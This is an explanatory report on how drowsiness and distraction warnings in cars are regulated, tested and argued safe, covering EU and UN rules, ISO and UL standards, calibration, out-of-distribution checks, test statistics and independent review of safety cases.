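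Optalert's *Direct Mapping to the KSS* promotes the company's Johns Drowsiness Scale as an alternative to the Karolinska scale. The Johns scale uses blinks and eyelid movements to give a score from 0 (very alert) to 10 (very drowsy) every minute. Optalert accurately describes the Karolinska scale as subjective, though it has a commercial interest in doing so. A score every minute could also detect changes that a rating every five minutes would miss. But matching the Johns scale to the Karolinska scale can carry over errors in the self-ratings.

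### Drivers who switch the warnings off

A driver can't turn off an EU drowsiness system but can silence its warnings until the car next starts. Carmakers can let drivers turn off the distraction system or just its warnings, but these also come back on at the next start. A driver who gets false alarms every day can therefore silence them every day, as Xiaomi's customer service in effect suggested to Mr Li.

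Experience with other warnings suggests that many drivers would switch drowsiness warnings off. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked cars brought to American dealerships for servicing, it found lane warnings or lane assistance switched on in only about half of them. Systems to prevent front collisions were on in more than nine out of ten. Drivers may be less patient with systems that interrupt them often. They could leave drowsiness warnings on more or less often than lane warnings.

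Euro NCAP awards points for driver monitoring only if it is on at the start of every trip, cannot be turned off with a single quick push of a button, and does not let drivers adjust its sensitivity. These conditions could make a system that works badly more irritating.

Euro NCAP therefore also has drivers test cars on public roads and note every drowsiness warning that sounds while they feel alert. If these drives reveal serious problems with driver acceptance, Euro NCAP can withhold the points for that feature, though it has not specified how many false warnings would lead it to do so. Unlike the EU's sensitivity test, the drives still give carmakers a reason to reduce false warnings.

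### What the EU's AI Act changes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats some AI used as a safety component of a product as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems generally have to manage risks, document how the system works and use training and test data that represent the people it will be used on. The data requirement would be directly relevant to detectors that work worse for some ethnic groups.

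However, these requirements don't apply directly to cars. The Act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws in Section B of its first annex, which leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle legislation. It also amended those laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules. In Regulation 2019/2144, the Act amended the article on automated vehicles, not the one under which the Commission wrote the drowsiness and distraction rules.

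The AI Act therefore doesn't require a carmaker to prove that its drowsiness camera was trained on representative faces. The Commission could add that requirement and a limit on false alarms to the drowsiness rule, but the current version dates from 2021, three years before the Act.

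## Methods for showing that a perception system is safe enough

The EU's approval test can catch a very poor drowsiness warning, but a test of ten drivers can't show how well the warning will work for everyone who buys the car. Engineers therefore write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Four standards with different scopes guide this work.

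### Faults, limits and training data

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is the oldest of the four. It covers only hazards from malfunctioning electronics and excludes their "nominal performance", meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. For example, if a driver-facing camera froze and kept sending the same picture of open eyes, the driver could fall asleep without a warning. Engineers following ISO 26262 would look for such faults, rate how dangerous each one is and add protection, such as a counter that shows whether each frame is new.

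The XPeng that docked points from a driver with narrow eyes may have had no fault. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers that kind of error. It concerns hazards that arise because the specification left something out or the system doesn't perform well enough. Engineers list conditions that could cause trouble, such as low sun, then test them and either change the design or restrict its use. They also have to search for conditions nobody has thought of.

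The scope of the ISO revision now in progress includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and remote assistance that affects a vehicle's decisions. It would therefore cover the wrong answer from Waymo's remote worker, and probably a driver who dozes off while a Level 2 car steers. It excludes deliberate abuse, which may let carmakers ignore people who hang weights on the steering wheel.

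Patel and colleagues argue that studies of ISO 21448 in automated driving rely on narrow examples and very specific datasets (The Regulatory Review, *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025).

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for AI, mainly machine learning. It covers wrong outputs from a trained model as well as hardware and design errors. The contents list of ISO's final draft includes a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and design to maintenance. For a drowsiness camera, that could mean deciding how many people with narrow eyes the training data needs, checking that it includes them, and adding more if complaints come in.

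UL 4600 sets criteria for judging the safety case as a whole. The *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, describes it as an umbrella over the other standards. It doesn't prescribe a technology or a layout for the safety case. Meeting the standard doesn't prove that a system is safe enough, because UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls its requirements necessary but "possibly not sufficient".

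| Standard | What it covers | Example in a drowsiness warning | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | The camera freezes | Draft of a new Part 8 went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | A working system that isn't good enough | Narrow eyes read as closed | ISO began studying a working draft of the revision in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI models and their data | Too few narrow-eyed people in the training data | First edition December 2024, already due for revision |
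| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives itself | Outside its scope, though the method carries over | Third edition, March 2023 |

The third edition of UL 4600 added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the first two standards are not enough by themselves for automation Levels 3 to 5, and adds UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083.

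### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions with much the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one is a regulation that binds the countries applying it, such as EU members and Japan. The other is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, which each decide whether to use it.

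UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. The binding version, Regulation No. 185, will take longer. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system drives at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They must submit a safety case, pass an audit of how they manage safety, fit a data recorder and report serious events after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure. The European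 Union already requires similar documentation for fully automated vehicles. China has published a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

The UN rules start at Level 3, so they don't cover drowsiness warnings in ordinary cars. But a Level 3 car has to check whether its driver is ready to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group proposed in September that the driver should also have to give "an appropriate response" before the car hands over control. This would help because a driver with open eyes may still be drunk or half asleep.

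Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 still have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan is worried that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash involving an end-to-end system, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The Tempe investigators could follow how the software's labels for the woman changed because Uber's system recorded them as a separate step, but an end-to-end model might not leave such a record.

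### A safety case for a drowsiness warning

A hypothetical drowsiness warning system uses an infrared camera, a chime and a dashboard symbol, and never brakes or steers. The manufacturer claims that it will warn drivers in at least 60 per cent of drowsy periods and give alert drivers no more than two false alarms in 100 hours. The claim applies to every group of drivers, not just to the average.

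The conditions of use cover any adult driver who is steering the car at more than 65 km/h, by day or night. They exclude dark glasses that hide the eyes, so the car has to alert the driver within ten seconds that the system can't work.

| Hazard | How it could hurt someone | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A drowsy driver trusts the silence and keeps going | Minimum detection rate for every group |
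| False alarm | It startles drivers, or they learn to ignore it or switch it off | Gentle first chime and a limit on false alarms |
| Hidden eyes | The driver thinks the system is still watching | Message within ten seconds |
| Frozen camera | The software keeps analysing an old picture of open eyes | Frame counter and fault message |

To gather evidence, the developers freeze the software and its thresholds. They recruit 240 people who were not involved in training or tuning it, and record each person for 20 alert hours and one drowsy period. The results below are invented.

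| Eye opening | People | Drowsy periods with a warning | False alarms | False alarms per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm or more | 200 | 150 (75 per cent) | 40 | 1.0 |
| Under 9 mm | 40 | 28 (70 per cent) | 24 | 3.0 |
| Everyone | 240 | 178 (74 per cent) | 64 | 1.3 |

The system meets both targets on average, but it gives the narrow-eyed group too many false alarms. Because that group has only 40 people, its detection rate is also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 55 to 82 per cent, so the true rate could be below 60 per cent. The developers would need to repeat this breakdown for glasses, skin tone, age and sex.

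Measuring each driver's own open eyes would be a better remedy than excluding narrow eyes from the conditions of use, because a carmaker can't choose who drives its cars the way a robotaxi company can keep its cars off difficult streets. The manufacturer would then have to test the new version on different people, because the first 240 have influenced the design.

Some doubt would remain even if every group passed. The labels might be wrong, and people behave differently when they know a researcher is recording them. The test also doesn't show what drivers do after a warning. If half of them stop for a rest, the system ends 37 per cent of drowsy periods, not 74. Some drivers may also set off tired because they expect the car to wake them. The safety case should state these doubts and explain how the manufacturer will investigate them once the cars are on sale.

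### Detecting unfamiliar input

To keep a classifier from assigning an unfamiliar image to one of its classes, developers can add a separate check that first compares the image with the training data. They record the average and standard deviation of each feature in the training images. For a new image, the software calculates how many standard deviations each feature is from its average, squares these numbers, adds them and takes the square root. If the result exceeds a limit, the software treats the image as unfamiliar.

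This could help with the loud singer who got a 98 per cent probability of yawning. Suppose that in the training yawns the mouth aspect ratio averages 0.8 and the jaw moves an average of 0.2 times a second, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The singer's ratio is 0.9 and the jaw moves 0.6 times a second, which are one and four standard deviations from the averages, so the distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. With a limit of 3, the software would reject the image instead of reporting a yawn.

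But if the singer holds one long note, the jaw slows to 0.2 movements a second, the distance drops to 1, and the check accepts the singer as a typical yawner. The check can only detect what is unusual in the features it measures. It also raises false alarms. If one familiar frame in a hundred exceeded the limit, the check would flag 18 familiar frames a minute at 30 frames a second.

Xie and Xiao's fatigue detector used disagreement between repeated runs of its network as a sign of uncertainty. Its accuracy still fell on unfamiliar datasets, because a network can detect that a case is unfamiliar and still classify it wrongly.

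### Making confidence match accuracy

When a drowsiness detector's confidence is calibrated, the driver is drowsy in 80 per cent of the minutes for which it gives an 80 per cent chance of drowsiness. If the driver is drowsy in only 60 per cent of those minutes, the detector is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

One common correction divides the detector's score z by a number T before turning it into a probability. Developers choose T using data from people the model wasn't trained on. With T = 2, a score of 3 gives 82 per cent instead of 95. This moves every probability closer to 50 per cent but keeps them in the same order, so the singer in the earlier example, with a score of 4, still gets the highest probability of yawning, at 88 per cent.

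Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a dataset in which half the minutes are drowsy. An output of 80 per cent is then four times as common in drowsy minutes as in alert ones. On a road where one minute in 100 is drowsy, the same output gives odds of drowsiness of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4 per cent. Developers can correct for this if they know how common drowsiness is among their drivers, but they usually don't.

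Xie and Xiao's detector was also less well calibrated on unfamiliar datasets, where a driver would most need its confidence scores to be reliable.

### Declining to judge

A detector with a usable measure of confidence can delay its decision in doubtful cases. It might warn when its confidence that the driver is drowsy is above 80 per cent, stay quiet below 20 per cent and collect more evidence in between. Xie and Xiao's system reduced its false alarms by waiting for more video when its confidence was low. However, waiting delays some warnings, and a driver who is already asleep may not have time to react.

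The car also needs a safe way to act when its perception system cannot tell what is happening. A Waymo car left it to a remote worker to judge whether a school bus was loading children, then drove on because the worker answered wrongly.

A detector that can decline to judge a driver may look fairer than it is. Suppose its judgements are right 90 per cent of the time for every group, but it judges 95 per cent of minutes for most drivers and only 40 per cent for those with narrow eyes. The detector gives the second group no protection for most of the drive. Manufacturers should therefore report, for each group, how often a system declines as well as how often it is right. Researchers make similar exclusions when they clean their data. The night-shift study, for instance, discarded 29 per cent of its videos, and a product that declined to judge those recordings would ignore the same share.

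### Two sensors with one blind spot

A second sensor can catch what the first one misses. On the Swiss test track, the software detected alcohol better with steering, pedal and speed data than with the camera alone. The gain depends on the sensors failing at different times.

Suppose two infrared cameras watch the driver from different angles and each misses 10 per cent of drowsy periods. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same period 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But suppose that in 8 per cent of drowsy periods the driver wears sunglasses that block infrared, and both cameras miss all of these. To miss 10 per cent overall, each camera must also miss about 2.2 per cent of the other periods. If those misses are independent, both cameras miss about 8 per cent of all drowsy periods (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022²), or about 80 in 1,000 instead of 10.

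| When the car warns | Missed if errors are independent | Missed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Either camera detects drowsiness | 1 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Both cameras detect drowsiness | 19 per cent | 12 per cent |

The second camera hardly helps, although each camera's own error rate is the same in both columns. Engineers have to test the sensors together to find such a problem, counting how often the second fails when the first has failed. Warning when either camera detects drowsiness also increases false alarms, unless both cameras always give false alarms at the same moments.

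A lane-position monitor would be a better complement to a driver-facing camera, because sunglasses don't affect it. However, it can't detect drowsiness while the car is steering itself. Both sensors could therefore miss a drowsy driver who is wearing dark glasses and using a Level 2 system.

Different sensors can also share the software that interprets their data. Uber's test car detected the woman in Tempe with radar and lidar, but the program that interpreted both discarded her past positions whenever it reclassified her, and adding another sensor would not have fixed that.

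### The rule of three

Manufacturers need many hours of driving to show that an error is rare. Suppose false alarms occur at random at a rate of r an hour. The chance of none in n independent hours is e^(−rn). If a test produces none, the 95 per cent upper bound on r is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a system that has run for 300 hours without a false alarm could still have a true rate as high as one in 100 hours. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 hours without a false alarm. If any occur, the test has to be longer.

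| False alarms during the test | Upper bound on the rate | Hours needed to show fewer than one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

Good systems can easily fail such a test. A system with a true rate of one false alarm in 3,000 hours is three times better than required, but it has a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one false alarm during a 3,000-hour test. A system would need a true rate of about one in 28,500 hours to have a 90 per cent chance of finishing the test without any.

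The hours also have to be independent, which is where driver monitoring runs into trouble. Ten people driving 300 hours each provide 3,000 hours but only ten faces. If false alarms come mainly from a few people whose eyes the camera always misreads, the number of people matters more than the number of hours. Ten people without a problem leave open the possibility that about 26 per cent of drivers have one. Getting that down to 1 per cent takes about 300 people. (For ten people, 3/n would give 30 per cent, because the rule is only approximate for small numbers.)

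Missed detections are even harder to test for. Showing that a system misses fewer than 1 per cent of drowsy periods takes about 300 such periods without a miss. If drivers have one drowsy period in every 100 hours, observing 300 takes about 30,000 hours of driving. By the same reasoning, showing that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a crash. A fleet of 100 cars that each cover 100,000 miles a year would need 30 years to drive that far.

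No manufacturer keeps its software unchanged for 30 years. Fifty test cars driving an hour a day need 60 days to collect 3,000 hours, and a new version may be ready by then. Strictly, the count of hours then starts again, because even a small change can introduce a new fault. After Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions, an old rule that had seemed harmless led its cars to pass school buses.

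A manufacturer can test a new version of a drowsiness warning by replaying old recordings through it, since a chime would not have changed what the camera recorded before it sounded. Replays are less reliable for a self-driving car because the recorded cars and pedestrians can't react if the new version brakes earlier.

### What simulation can add

Simulation lets engineers test rare situations that would take years to encounter on the road, without anyone getting hurt when the car fails. They can have a pedestrian cross in front of the car at 20 speeds, from 10 distances and in five kinds of light, which makes 1,000 tests, and repeat all of them for each new version of the system.

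But these runs don't count towards the 3,000 hours. Engineers chose the scenes, so the share of failures doesn't show how often failures would occur on real roads. A simulator also leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed ideal sensors. A drowsy face is probably harder to simulate than a crossing pedestrian, because researchers don't fully agree on what drowsiness looks like.

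The usual way to check a simulation is to run the same scenes on a track. If the real car stops in 20 metres and the simulated one in 19, the model is probably good enough for braking on that surface, but it may still simulate glare or a wet road inaccurately. A June 2026 proposal for the UN template, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it is studying simulation as a "complementary tool". It is also testing augmented reality, which puts virtual objects in front of real cars, and trip recorders that would take measurements independently of the car's own sensors.

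### Monitoring and retesting after release

Customers soon drive a new model for far more hours than any test fleet. To learn from this driving, the manufacturer has to decide in advance what to record, what counts as a warning sign and how it will respond. Crashes are the clearest sign but the rarest, so companies look for earlier ones, such as near misses.

The European Commission tested two such indicators on American recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both results are good, but the indicators suit only certain kinds of danger. A Waymo that slowly passes a stopped school bus on an empty road could have normal values for both. Monitoring for that fault requires counting illegal passes directly.

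Drivers respond to false alarms from a drowsiness camera by complaining or switching the warning off, which leaves evidence that missed detections usually don't. A manufacturer could compare how often drivers with different eye openings silence the warning, without collecting video or asking about ethnicity. This comparison would reveal little about drivers who fell asleep without being warned.

A proposal in the UN talks on AI in vehicles, reported by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers re-examine the safety argument whenever their monitoring detects drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives or in how well it works.

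Every correction needs to be tested on both past failures and new cases. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash tested only the known faults. Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the company installed a correction across its fleet.

An update can also reduce the total number of errors while making the system worse for some people. Suppose an old version makes 200 errors in 10,000 recorded minutes and a new one makes 150. If 60 of those 150 are errors the old version didn't make, and all 60 involve people with glasses, the new version is worse for them. Developers should compare the versions case by case before releasing the update.

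The Netherlands has suggested that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including its data and updates, so that they don't have to repeat the approval for each new model. That would let companies correct faults quickly. It would also rely heavily on the company's own tests, and the tests before Waymo's August 2025 update missed a serious fault.

### Whether manufacturers can judge their own safety cases

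Under the binding UN regulation, a government approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and a bill before Congress would extend that approach. U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in February, would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system. The safety case would have to explain how the system detects pedestrians, emergency workers and school buses, but the manufacturer would give it to the regulator only on request.

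Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called these requirements "problematic" because manufacturers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, argued for national standards that allow "safe and immediate deployment". She said that self-driving cars will reduce crashes and that other countries are quickly getting ahead. House members advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, who had co-written the draft, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it.

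The bill also fits awkwardly into American law, which requires safety standards to "be stated in objective terms". Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes the resulting standard as "like no other". Two competent people can read the same safety case and disagree, whereas a brake test gives a distance in metres.

The main argument for outside review is about incentives. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor who works for a head of engineering who will get a large bonus if the car is released on time and will fire an assessor who objects. Even an honest person would find it hard to object. Koopman considers a review independent only if the reviewers are competent and have no stake in the answer beyond having used sound judgement.

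Existing standards require safety reviewers to be only partly independent. ISO 26262 has four levels of independence, and at the highest the reviewer comes from outside the department that did the work. Koopman objects that this doesn't protect the reviewer from pressure higher up in the company. UL 4600 requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and, for life-critical systems, requires an external body to accredit their independence. But the reviewer can still be an employee, and the company doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside.

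Manufacturers can reasonably object to outside review because they understand their systems better than any outsider and have trade secrets to protect. A confidential review by a regulator would protect the secrets, but the lack of expertise is harder to solve. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) says that systematic methods for evaluating safety cases "remain underdeveloped", so an outside reviewer might approve a weak case because it is long and well organised.

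An outside reviewer with no stake in the release date might well have questioned Uber's design, though. The company trained its operators to expect pedestrians in the middle of a block, while its software assigned such pedestrians no goal. The reviewer could have noticed this contradiction by comparing the training manual with the software's specification, without being an expert in machine learning. But the same reviewer could have approved Waymo's software in July 2025 without knowing about the update released in August. Outside review would therefore have to cover important updates as well as the first release, which is slower and more expensive than what either side of the argument in Congress has proposed.
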